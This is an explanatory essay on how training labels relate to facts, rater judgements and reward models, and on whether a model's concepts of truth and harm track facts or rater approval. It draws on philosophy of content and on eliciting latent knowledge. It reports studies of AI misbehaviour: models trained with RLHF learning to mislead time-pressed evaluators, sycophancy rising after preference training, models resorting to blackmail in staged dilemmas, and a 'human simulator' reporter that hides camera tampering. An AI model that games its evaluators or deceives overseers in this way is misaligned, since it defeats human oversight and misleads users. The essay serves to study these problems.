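# Whether a model's concepts of approval, harm and honesty are grounded in raters, labels or facts, and how to test it

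## How a fact becomes a training label

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Developers build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by training a model on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then training it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests (post-training). During post-training, people, programs or other AI models judge the assistant's answers as good or bad, harmful or harmless, honest or misleading, and those judgements shape its later answers.

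A reader may mistakenly approve a false answer or object to a harmless one. A model learns its concepts of harm and honesty partly from such judgements, so what those concepts refer to is an open question.

The *underlying fact* is what is true of the item being judged, such as whether a claim is correct or an act would injure someone. The *rater* is the person, AI model or program that judges an output during training. The *label* is the recorded result of the judgement, such as a score, ranking or category, and it is the only part of the judgement that training uses. The *training chain* is the sequence from underlying fact to judgement to label to trained model.

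OpenAI said in 2025 that it takes a pretrained model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) gave the fullest public record of such a process in *Olmo 3*, releasing their data and intermediate versions of their models as well as the finished ones. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the stages up to the end of pretraining took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

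### One wrong answer, from fact to score

Suppose a woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks an assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant drafts two answers. Answer A is clear and well organised. It gives the usual dose, warns about stomach irritation and adds, in passing, that ibuprofen does not interact with lithium. Answer B is shorter and more hesitant, and advises her to ask a pharmacist first because ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood. B is right, because ibuprofen can slow the kidneys' removal of lithium, and too much lithium is poisonous. The steps that follow in this example are ordinary practice.

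A paid rater with no medical training gets a few minutes to compare the two answers, without access to the patient or her blood tests. The rater's judgement therefore depends largely on her own habits rather than on the underlying fact. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier findings that people under time pressure rely on shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve flawed answers that are assertive, wordy or sycophantic (flattering the reader or agreeing with her). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

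Their own experiment suggests how often this happens. They hired 35 experienced readers and gave them three minutes to review a long passage, a question, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them. Before the model had any reinforcement learning, the readers were wrong in 41 to 43 percent of cases, while random guessing would be wrong in about half. Ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests, misjudged 31 percent of programs. The items were hard and the time limits tight, so these rates should not be applied to easy questions, but the lithium question isn't easy for a lay rater.

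Our rater picks A, and the company stores her choice. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard form of such a record as a prompt, two candidate responses, and a digit, 0 or 1, for which response the rater preferred. The record doesn't include her reasons, and the digit is the same whether she was nearly certain or close to indifferent. Recording can also introduce errors, such as a wrong click or two swapped columns. Because the record doesn't show who chose or how carefully, it is easy to treat "A is better than B" as a property of the answers.

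The next step turns many such records into a *reward model*, a model that predicts raters' preferences and whose score then serves to train another model. It takes a prompt x and an answer and returns one number, r. Developers commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the stored choices as well as possible. The formula includes nothing about lithium or about which answer is true. If raters erred at random, choosing A one day and B the next, their mistakes would largely cancel over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes with a pattern do not cancel. If raters regularly prefer the confident answer about drug interactions they cannot check, then confidence predicts the label, and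 the reward model will score confident answers highly. A *learnable error* is a mistake by raters or in recording that follows a pattern a model can predict.

The reward model also extends the raters' judgements to answers that none of them saw, and this can introduce errors of its own. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Researchers tested Claude in staged dilemmas where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, and tried training it on transcripts of good behaviour in similar situations. When an AI judge with written instructions selected the transcripts, the rate of misconduct fell from 22 to 15 percent. Selecting them by the score of Anthropic's preference model (its name for a reward model) worked even less well. The researchers think this was because the preference model was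 poorly calibrated about proper conduct in such situations.

In the last step, the assistant trains on the reward model's score, with no human rater involved. It produces many answers, and training reinforces the ones that score well, whatever the reason. An assistant could raise its score on drug questions by getting the pharmacology right or just by sounding more certain.

Wen and colleagues measured which of these happened in their tasks. They distinguish three rewards that match the links of the chain: R* for correctness, R^human for the judgment of a person with limited time, and R^train for the automatic substitute used in training. After reinforcement learning against R^train, human approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for the reading answers, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for the programs. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. With the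 reward model built for the reading task, readers accepted 65 percent of wrong answers, up from 41 percent.

Wen and colleagues had too little rating data on the programs to fit a reward model, so they approximated the raters by counting a program as good if it passed the two simplest tests. This training signal was closer to the raters' verdicts than to actual correctness. It correlated with the verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one rater with another (0.63), while actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

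Even R* relies on human judgement or tests to establish the facts. For the reading questions, three to five people without a time limit decided which answer was correct, and the programs were checked with a longer list of tests, about 34 per problem. What experimenters call ground truth is often just a more careful judgement, which is a problem for any study that claims to compare a model with the facts.

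Some developers leave out the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as training the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. This removes one source of distortion, but the assistant in our example would still learn from a pair in which A is the chosen answer.

### Four pipelines

Human ranking is only one way to produce a label. The table sets it beside three others.

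| Pipeline | Underlying fact | Rater | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ranking | Whether the answer is correct, safe or useful | A paid worker or a user | Which answer the person preferred |
| AI rater with written rules | Whether the answer meets the rule, and whether it has the quality that the rule is meant to secure | A language model that has the rules before it | A ranking or score from that model |
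| Program that runs tests | Whether the solution does what the task requires | The testing program, and behind it whoever wrote the tests | Pass or fail |
| Ordinary text in pretraining | Whatever the text is about | Nobody rates the model's output; the writer judged the subject | The next token in the text |

People still do part of this work at the largest companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers engaged through data-work platforms for tasks that include "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

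AI raters now do a good deal of the rating too. Anthropic has written a long document on how Claude should think and behave, and *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude uses it to produce training data for later versions, including "rankings of possible responses". In a related method, an AI judge assesses a response against each of a list of explicit criteria, and the results are combined into a single number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

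With written rules, a label can be wrong because the AI rater misapplied the rule or because it correctly applied a rule that suits the case badly. A rule can also produce the right label without anyone considering the relevant facts. For example, a rule that favours answers recommending a pharmacist would select answer B even if no person or AI had considered how ibuprofen affects lithium. A model could learn from that label only that mentioning pharmacists is rewarded.

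For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the learned reward model with a fixed procedure that compares a result with a known solution or runs the program through tests. *RubricHub* (2026) notes that this requires a task with a clear ground truth. For such tasks, the label follows the facts closely but not perfectly. After Wen and colleagues trained models against the two simplest tests, the models produced partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the human evaluators wrote.

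Some preference labels record no judgement of the answer at all. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3 that were labelled by model size, with the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model chosen over the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those of a pool of 23 models. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after this stage of training. Training only on the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged produced less sycophantic agreement than training only on the pairs labelled by model size. These results come from one small model.

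### Words that come before any rater

Pretraining, the last row of the table, happens first and doesn't require anyone to mark anything as true, harmful or approved. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how it works. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and uses the context so far to estimate the probability of every possible next token. Training then compares the estimate with the token that follows and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

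A model is therefore trained on vast numbers of sentences containing "honest" and "harmful" before any rater judges its output. OpenAI says the training text for GPT-6 Astra exceeds 10 trillion tokens and includes general web content, reference works and technical documentation. Writers of such text used these words in different ways. Some called a drug harmful because it damaged people's kidneys, others because an authority had banned it or because everyone they knew disapproved of it. So pretraining text already mixes facts, opinions and rules, in proportions that nobody has measured.

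Developers count on some of this surviving. In the preface to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic explains that it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training. What a model learns from such text can also cause trouble. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' harmlessness training consisted of chat, without tools that let a model take actions. Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved in the staged dilemmas because post-training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on expectations about AIs learned from stories in the pretraining text. In support, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.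 Text without ratings can therefore change how a model acts on questions of harm. But a change in behavior does not show which facts or opinions the model's concept of harm concerns, so researchers also look inside the model.

### Activations, probes, directions and steering

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token. These numbers, called *activations*, carry the information that later layers use. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations. For example, they might run a thousand true and false medical statements through the model, save the activations, and train a probe to tell the true statements from the false ones. If the probe also classifies new statements correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with truth, or with another property that the true statements happened to share,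 such as being widely believed.

A list of several thousand activations defines a point in a space with as many dimensions. A *direction* is a line in that space along which a property such as "true" or "harmful" appears to vary, for example with false statements towards one end and true ones towards the other. *Steering* means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Steering along a supposed truth direction might, for example, make an assistant withdraw its claim about ibuprofen and lithium. This would give some evidence that the model's output depends on the information, whereas a probe shows only that the information is present.

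None of these tools shows what to call the property it finds. In the case of the woman with the sore back, answer A was false, but the rater approved it and the label marked it as the better answer. If a model trained on many cases like this one classes answer A as honest and harmless, it may have made a mistake about lithium, or it may have correctly judged what raters approve. In most training examples the facts, the rater's approval and the label agree, so correct feedback alone cannot settle what a model has learned. Philosophers also have rival theories of what makes a concept about one thing and not another. We therefore need to find out which of the three the model's concept follows when they disagree.

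## What it means for a concept to be grounded in one link of the chain

Three questions about a concept are easy to confuse: what caused someone to have it, what it tracks, and what makes a use of it correct. Suppose a girl learns which mushrooms are poisonous from her grandmother, who wrongly believes that one harmless species is deadly. The grandmother's teaching caused the girl's concept. The girl's judgments also track her grandmother's, because she would have judged the same mushrooms differently if her grandmother had taught her a different list. But she is mistaken when she calls the harmless species poisonous, because "poisonous" is correct only if the mushroom would make people ill. If she had instead learned the concept "mushroom that grandmother refuses to cook", she might have sorted every mushroom the same way and been right each time.

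For a language model, asking about causes does not single out one link of the training chain, because every link usually contributed.

Experiments can test what a state inside a model tracks. The state *tracks* whether a claim is true (F) if it changes when F changes while the rater's approval (J) and the recorded label (L) stay the same. A finished model receives only text, so in practice researchers compare different claims, such as a true one and a false one that raters approve equally often.

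A concept is *grounded in* the link that determines whether its use is correct. Tracking a link isn't enough to show that the concept is grounded in it, since the girl's verdicts follow her grandmother's and can still be wrong about the mushrooms. Inferring grounding from tracking requires a theory of *content*, the philosophers' term for what a representation is about.

### Reference to the world, and to which part of it

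Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a language model's internal states can be about anything outside language, independently of the meaning people project onto them. They call the connection between a representation and the thing it is about *referential grounding*. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both have it. They distinguish it from four other things researchers call grounding: a word's links to perception and movement (sensorimotor), to other words (relational), to the shared understanding of people in conversation (communicative) and to a store of information (epistemic). Each of these connects one representation with another, which leaves open how any representation connects with the world.

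Even if a model's states can refer to the world, that leaves open which part of the world they refer to. A rater's approval is as much a part of the world as the effect of ibuprofen on the kidneys. If a model's concept of honesty referred to raters' approval, the concept would be fully grounded in the referential sense, but in something its developers did not intend.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that most expressions have several possible interpretations, that only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes can determine which one is meant, and that language models lack such attitudes. On this view, the model's word "honest" isn't grounded in any link of the chain, though one could still ask what the model's internal states track.

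### Causes, correlations and functions

Causal-historical accounts explain what a word refers to by its history. In Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980), a name refers to whatever someone first gave it to, and later speakers inherit that reference by using the name as earlier speakers did, even if they are wrong about almost everything else about the thing named. This explains how a speaker who knows little about lithium, or perhaps a model, could refer to it. It helps less with a concept learned from ratings, because a true answer, an approving rater and a recorded digit are usually all present when the model learns it. Something other than the history has to determine which of the three the concept refers to.

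Informational accounts look for a correlation. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes this as the most popular approach to explaining how a physical system can represent the world, and associates it with Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor. Its difficulty with the training chain shows up in a small calculation. Take 1,000 claims, half of them true, and suppose raters approve 450 of the true ones and 50 of the false ones. Now imagine a state in the model that is active for exactly the claims that raters approve:

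P(approved | state active) = 500/500 = 1

P(true | state active) = 450/500 = 0.9

The state carries information about approval and, a little less reliably, about truth. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske required that the condition have a probability of 1 given the state, which would make approval rather than truth the content here. But if the state were ever active without approval, then by this standard it would not carry information about approval at all. A theory of content needs to allow a state to represent something and sometimes misrepresent it.

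Teleological theories, or *teleosemantics*, allow for error by appealing to function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* places them among attempts to explain in broadly physical terms how mental states can be about things. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. A heart therefore malfunctions if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps silently. Similarly, a state represents a thing if the state persisted through evolution or learning because it carried information about that thing, and it misrepresents when it occurs in the thing's absence.

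### The frog, the fly and the retina

When a small dark object, usually a fly, crosses a frog's view, certain cells in the frog's visual system fire and it snaps. The object blocks some light, a dark spot moves across the retina, and a signal travels to the cells. If the firing means that a fly is there, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake, but if it means "dark spot on the retina", the frog has made no mistake, because the spot was there. A state correlates with every step of the chain that leads to it, so a theory of content has to explain why the state represents one step rather than another. Philosophers call this the *distality problem*.

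Dretske raised the problem in *Misrepresentation* (1986) using bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets steer them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into that water. One could say that the bacterium misrepresented where the safe water was, or that it correctly represented the local magnetic field and was unlucky. Dretske thought that for such a simple creature nothing determined which description was correct. He proposed a solution for animals that can detect the same thing by several routes and learn new ones. If an animal recognises a predator by sight, smell or sound, the resulting state has no single sensory stimulus to represent, and the predator is what the routes have in common.

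In *Biosemantics* (1989), Ruth Millikan argues that what a state represents depends on what uses it. The bacterium's swimming mechanism keeps it alive only if it swims toward oxygen-free water, so its magnet represents the direction of that water. A frog's stomach needs food, not dark spots on the retina, so the frog's visual state represents food. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau applies this idea to vervet monkeys, which climb trees on hearing one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because the hearers' responses would help them survive when those predators are present. In Millikan's terms, the monkey that gives the call is the *producer* and the monkey that responds is the *consumer*, and the consumer's behaviour determines the call's content.

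Karen Neander focused instead on the system that produces the representation. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), she held that the frog's cells represent something small, dark and moving because their function is to respond to such things. She argued that the cells represent the object rather than the pattern it makes on the retina, because the frog's visual system responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

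In the training chain, the underlying fact corresponds to the fly, and the rater's judgement and the label are the steps in between. The fly both causes the dark spot and feeds the frog, so a frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry. In training, however, the reward depends on the label, so the model is rewarded for matching it even when it is wrong. The comparison with the frog therefore doesn't establish that a model's concept of truth is grounded in the facts.

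A closer comparison would be a tank of frogs whose keeper watches them through smeared glass. He drops in food whenever a frog snaps at what he takes to be a fly. If he regularly mistakes raisins for flies, frogs that snap at raisins will eat well and breed. After many generations, it would be much less clear that the frogs' cells represented flies.

The three solutions give different results for a model. On Millikan's, the result depends on who counts as the consumer. One candidate is the woman with the sore back, who needs an answer that is true of lithium. Another is the later layers of the network, which use the state to choose words and which training shaped to produce words that score well. Neander's distinction seems to reverse during reinforcement learning, because getting the pharmacology right is a means of earning approval and not the other way round. The usual order holds for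 the developers, who collect approval as a means of getting correct answers.

Dretske's solution is the easiest to turn into an experiment. A model may learn about drug interactions from textbooks, lay raters, pharmacists and exam questions with known answers. If one internal state responds in the same way to what the model learned from each source, and the sources have no error in common, the best candidate for what they share is the facts about drug interactions. If every source also favours confident writing, there are again two candidates, the facts and confident writing.

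### The argument from fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a teleosemantic theory to argue that language models can refer to the world. Their 2026 summary of the published paper gives the argument in roughly these steps:

1. A state is about something if it carries information about that thing, and if selection preserved the state because carrying the information helped the system persist or reproduce.
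2. People who live in the world wrote the training text, so a model trained on it has indirect informational links to what they wrote about.
3. Developers fine-tune chatbots for norms such as helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy, and this preserves states that help the model give accurate answers.
4. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is.
5. The preserved states are therefore about the world.

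The argument changed between versions. The 2023 preprint relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and secondarily on tasks that a model picks up from examples in its prompt. It also discussed structural resemblances. GPT-3, for instance, had learned to give numerical colour codes for colour words it had not been shown, which suggested that its representations of the words were arranged much like the colours themselves. The preprint concluded that such correspondences are too easy to find to establish reference on their own. It acknowledged that, on some prominent theories, learning could establish reference without any process of selection.

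The version published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026 names an informational link and a history of selection as its two conditions. A June 2025 revision had already treated training as selection through learning and divided the case into an argument from post-training and a more cautious one from pretraining.

The pretraining argument relies on Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but its activations came to encode which squares were empty and which held the current player's pieces or the opponent's. When researchers changed the encoding of one piece from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the model tracked the state of the board because this was the most efficient way to predict moves, since a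 few facts about the board explain a huge variety of transcripts. They expect this to happen only in limited domains.

Medical writing is a harder case than Othello, where the rules tie every transcript to the board. What a person writes next about ibuprofen depends on what that person believes, and if many writers share a mistake, their belief predicts the text better than the pharmacology does. A model that predicts such text efficiently could therefore represent the writer's beliefs, or represent belief and fact separately.

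The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure such as fine-tuning determined whether a model has content, since fine-tuning isn't what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content doesn't depend on being impressive, since many simple organisms have states with content. On their view, fine-tuning can introduce a new standard of success even if it contributes little to a model's abilities.

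This is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend more on the third step. They illustrate that step with a dataset in which judges rank answers by truthfulness alone, and direct preference optimisation then trains the model on the rankings. The example assumes that the judges can tell which answer is more truthful. In the same passage, the states acquire the role of tracking whatever lets the model "satisfy human preferences for truthfulness". In the lithium case, the rater prefers truthful answers but picks the false one.

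Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model that sometimes hallucinates can still have states about the world, provided that training selected those states for carrying information about it. This covers a model that falls short of its training signal, but when the signal itself is systematically wrong, the selection goes wrong too. They also set aside traditional worries about whether content is determinate, which they consider misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. That may be reasonable when the question is whether a model's states are about anything beyond text, but the question here is which of two contents a state has.

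### A rater who is wrong in a pattern

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), accepts the teleosemantic framework for the sake of argument but draws a different conclusion, that current models have trouble meeting the condition about selection history. In its account, states in a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning then redirects representation towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in annotations of a model's outputs. The paper adds that a system may not need states directed at the world to be competent about it, at least where understanding is concerned.

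Suppose the model has learned to treat the false answer about lithium as true because the lay raters preferred confident answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument suggests that the model has misrepresented the pharmacology, whereas on the ICML paper's view it has correctly represented what people believe.

The case for belief starts from the label, the only thing that training uses. Once it is fixed, the fact makes no further difference to whether training reinforces a given answer:

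P(reinforced | L, J, F) = P(reinforced | L)

The frog's situation is different because whether a fly caused the dark spot affects the frog's survival, even when the spot is the same.

The same reasoning may go too far, however. Once the label is fixed, the rater's belief makes no further difference either, so the content should be the label. If a reward model stands between the labels and the assistant, the content should be the reward model's score. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, comes close to this end of the chain when he argues that language models represent a class of appropriate text constructed by their makers, and not directly the world. Anyone who holds that the content is the rater's belief has to explain why we may trace it back from the label to the belief but not further, to the fact.

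One possible explanation is that a concept is about the link furthest from the reward that still fits the pattern of reward. Which link that is depends on which errors the model can learn. Scattered wrong clicks largely cancel, so the model learns what the raters judged. If someone had swapped two columns for every question about medicine, the model would learn the pattern in the record instead. If the raters made only scattered mistakes, the pattern in their labels would match the pattern of the facts. The same concept could therefore be about facts in simple arithmetic, where raters seldom go wrong, and about approval in pharmacology.

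Whether the lithium answer is a mistake depends on how much of the history counts. If the model uses one internal state for truth on every topic, and raters were right about most topics, the state probably persisted because it carried information about facts. In that case, the answer is a mistake. If the model has a separate state for medical claims, which it learned mainly from answers the raters got wrong, there is much less reason to call it a mistake. Researchers can investigate whether a model has one such state or several.

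Selection also happens outside the training run. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention that developers, like the makers of other artefacts, make many design choices when they build a model. A company that discovered its raters were wrong about lithium would probably correct the labels or hire pharmacists. The facts matter again at this level because discovering the error would change what training rewards. But this process helps only with mistakes that somebody is likely to discover, and a developer might also keep a model because customers like its answers.

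### Borrowed reference

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, and many couldn't say what enriching it involves. Their thoughts can still be about uranium because they learned the word from others, who learned it from others, in a chain going back to people who worked with the substance. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this example to defend the indirect links in their second premise, and they regard a language model as one more link in such a chain of testimony.

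Philosophers developed the idea of *deference* for human speakers. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms by "elm" because he relied on people who could tell them apart. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge described a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is wrong, and he accepts this when his doctor tells him. His concept was about arthritis even when he misapplied it.

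The rater in the lithium example is in the patient's position. When she marks answer A as correct, she means that it is in fact correct, not just that she believes it, so she would take it back if a pharmacist told her about the kidneys. This shows that the claim that fine-tuning directs representation towards human beliefs is ambiguous. A model might adopt the rater's belief and so have a false belief about ibuprofen, as the girl had a false belief about a mushroom. Or it might represent that the rater believes ibuprofen to be safe, which is a true belief about the rater.

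Deference could therefore ground a concept in facts even when every rater who taught it was wrong, but it has limits. Burge's patient is disposed to accept correction from doctors, which is a large part of why we count him as meaning arthritis. A model may have no comparable disposition, or may accept correction from anybody, as a sycophantic assistant does. It also has to be clear whom to defer to. Pharmacologists can correct a rater about lithium, but no one has comparable authority over whether she approved the answer.

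In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a broader position, *externalism*, which holds that facts outside a speaker or system help to fix what its words mean. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imagined neural network that classes loan applicants as high risk. They think an engineer who wanted to know why its output means "high risk" would have to look at how people built and trained it and at the practices it belongs to, because its internal calculations would not explain this. Existing externalist theories refer to human intentions and perceptions, so Cappelen and Dever propose to remove what is peculiar to humans and keep the more abstract relation, which can then apply to a machine.

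Their proposal removes one obstacle for deference, because a machine might not need humanlike intentions to inherit a meaning, but it does not by itself settle which link grounds the concept. Suppose one bank trains SmartCredit on records of which borrowers defaulted, and another trains it on loan officers' ratings. The second system's output might mean that the applicant is likely to default or that an officer would rate the applicant badly. An externalist would ask what the second bank used the ratings for. If it treated them as estimates of default and would have discarded any that proved wrong, there is a good case that the output is about default. There is a good case that it is about the ratings if the bank wanted to reproduce its officers' decisions. Raters' instructions raise similar questions, since "choose the answer you like better" and "choose the answer that is factually correct"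 set different standards even for a rater who would pick the same answers under both.

### What an experiment could settle

A tracking experiment would be more informative if it showed a state in the model following the facts than if it showed the state following approval. If the state followed the facts about drug interactions even where the raters consistently approved the opposite, it would be hard to maintain that the state is about approval, since it would be wrong about approval in exactly the cases where this lowered the model's reward. If the state followed approval instead, the model may have an accurate concept of approval, or it may have a concept of truth and some false beliefs, like the girl with the mushrooms.

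Further tests could help separate these two possibilities by changing what the model is told. If the model is using a concept of approval, its verdict on answer A should change when the prompt replaces the lay rater with a pharmacologist, even though the facts about lithium haven't changed. If it is using a concept of truth, its verdict should change when the prompt includes a sound study of the kidneys that lay raters haven't read. A model may well have both concepts, so the test has to target a particular state or a particular use of a word, such as "honest" in the model's account of its own answer.

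Fodor's version of the informational account suggests a test by retraining. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he considered a horse that someone mistakes for a cow on a dark night. He argued that the resulting thought is about cows, since horses cause it only because cows do, and not the other way round. Researchers could approximate this test of dependence by continuing a model's training with raters whose approval no longer correlates with truth. If the state soon varies with approval instead of the facts, its earlier correlation with the facts probably depended on approval. The comparison isn't exact, since retraining might give the state new content instead of revealing what it had before.

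Researchers can test teleosemantic claims about why a state persisted when the training data are public, as they are for Olmo 3. They could remove the comparisons that raters got wrong, retrain the model and check whether the same state forms. If it forms just as readily, the wrong labels do not explain why it exists.

Even complete data would leave part of these theories untested. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an untrained model that by chance has exactly the same parameters as a trained one. It would produce the same outputs from the same activations, but they hold that its states would be about nothing because it has no history of selection. On their view, examining a finished model cannot establish its content unless one also knows how the model came about.

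The same difficulty arises in a more realistic case involving raters. Suppose one company asks its raters which answers are true, and the raters make some honest mistakes. Another company asks its raters which answers most people would believe. By coincidence, the two groups give the same verdict on every item. The companies then run the same training procedure from the same starting point and end up with identical models. An externalist could hold that the first model has a concept of truth and the second a concept of popular belief. No one could tell the models apart by probing or questioning them. The evidence for the difference would be in the instructions the companies gave their raters.

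The content might also match neither set of instructions. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's states have content that matches no human concept, because the model learned under unusual conditions. In the lithium case, the content could be a mixture of accuracy, confidence and good organisation that people have no word for. If researchers considered only truth, approval and label as candidates, they would assign such a state to whichever of the three it most resembled.

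## Why correct feedback does not settle what the model has learned

A model trained only on correct labels can still stop following the facts once its raters can no longer check them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the example of a diamond in a vault.

An AI system operates the vault's locks and other equipment, often in ways too complicated for people to follow. Its *predictor* takes the camera's current view and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The system looks for plans whose predicted videos people would judge good. But a plan that ends with a fake diamond or a picture in front of the camera can produce the same video as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

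If the predictor gets the video right by predicting that someone will tamper with the camera, its internal states must contain information about the tampering. Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a *reporter*, another part of the network that reads those states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers train the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly in hard ones.

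Two quite different reporters would answer every easy case correctly and so have the same training error. A *direct translator* reports what the model itself represents as true. If the predictor represents what is at each position in space, the translator finds the position of the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer its evaluator would judge true. Christiano and colleagues call it a human simulator, since their evaluators are people. It takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude. If a thief has taken the diamond and put a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

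A wrong answer is a failure of this kind only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model has the information to recognize the error. A direct translator with mistaken information about pharmacology would say something false about lithium, but that would not be a failure of this kind.

Christiano drew a similar contrast in earlier blog posts about training a model on questions that people can answer reliably. The *intended policy* was to answer honestly and as well as the model could. The *instrumental policy* was to give whatever answer would score well, which on these questions is also the right answer. He gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. First, some of the human answers might be predictably wrong, and a model that copied the errors would score better. Second, a model that already had to predict people for some other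 task could reuse that ability, whereas to answer honestly it might have to learn a new way to put its representations into words.

### Ten thousand labels

A numerical example shows how these two reasons differ. Suppose raters judge 10,000 yes-or-no items and get 5 percent wrong by following a rule the model could learn, such as approving every confident answer about a certain group of drugs. Recording errors then reverse 1 percent of the judgements at random.

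A model that follows the raters matches the label whenever the recording is correct, which is 99.0 percent of the time. A model that follows the facts matches the label when rater and recording are both right. It also matches in the rare case where a recording error happens to reverse a rater's mistake:

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941

The model that knows more about drugs therefore gets 490 more labels "wrong". If the developers find and remove the 500 misjudged items, both models match 99.0 percent of the remaining 9,500. The table also includes a model that follows the labels themselves, which does better than the raters only if the recording errors also follow a rule. The column for that case assumes the rule affects well-judged and misjudged items equally often.

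| What the model follows | All items, random recording errors | Misjudged items removed | All items, recording errors follow a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 94.1% | 99.0% | 94.1% |
| Raters' judgements | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Labels | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100% |

The raters' advantage can also be measured in bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Suppose each model states its answers with the confidence its record justifies, which is 99.0 percent for the rater-following model and 94.1 percent for the fact-following one. The original labels then favour the rater-following model by about 0.24 bits per item, or some 2,400 bits in all. A learning method would need a very strong bias towards facts to outweigh this evidence, and twice as much data would double the evidence. Once the misjudged items are removed, the labels provide exactly zero bits, however many well-judged items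 the developers add. The result then depends entirely on the learning method's biases.

Developers could also add correct labels for items that ordinary raters would misjudge. If a pharmacologist relabelled the 500 items correctly, the model that simulates lay raters would fall to matching 94.1 percent of the labels. A model that simulates the pharmacologist would still match 99.0 percent, but it would repeat the pharmacologist's mistakes.

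Christiano and colleagues work through several rounds of this escalation. They first let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the result herself. If she exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, an observer who thinks of only three others will miss it. But a reporter could simulate an ideally careful person who checks all hundred, and it would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows. Next they let AI assistants extend what people understand. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person such assistance can produce, but the predictor may have learned things that would take far more computation to teach to people. Finally they imagine people adopting whatever picture of the world predicts the videos best. That picture might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, and then nobody could use it to label the answers.

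### Two theorems about evaluators

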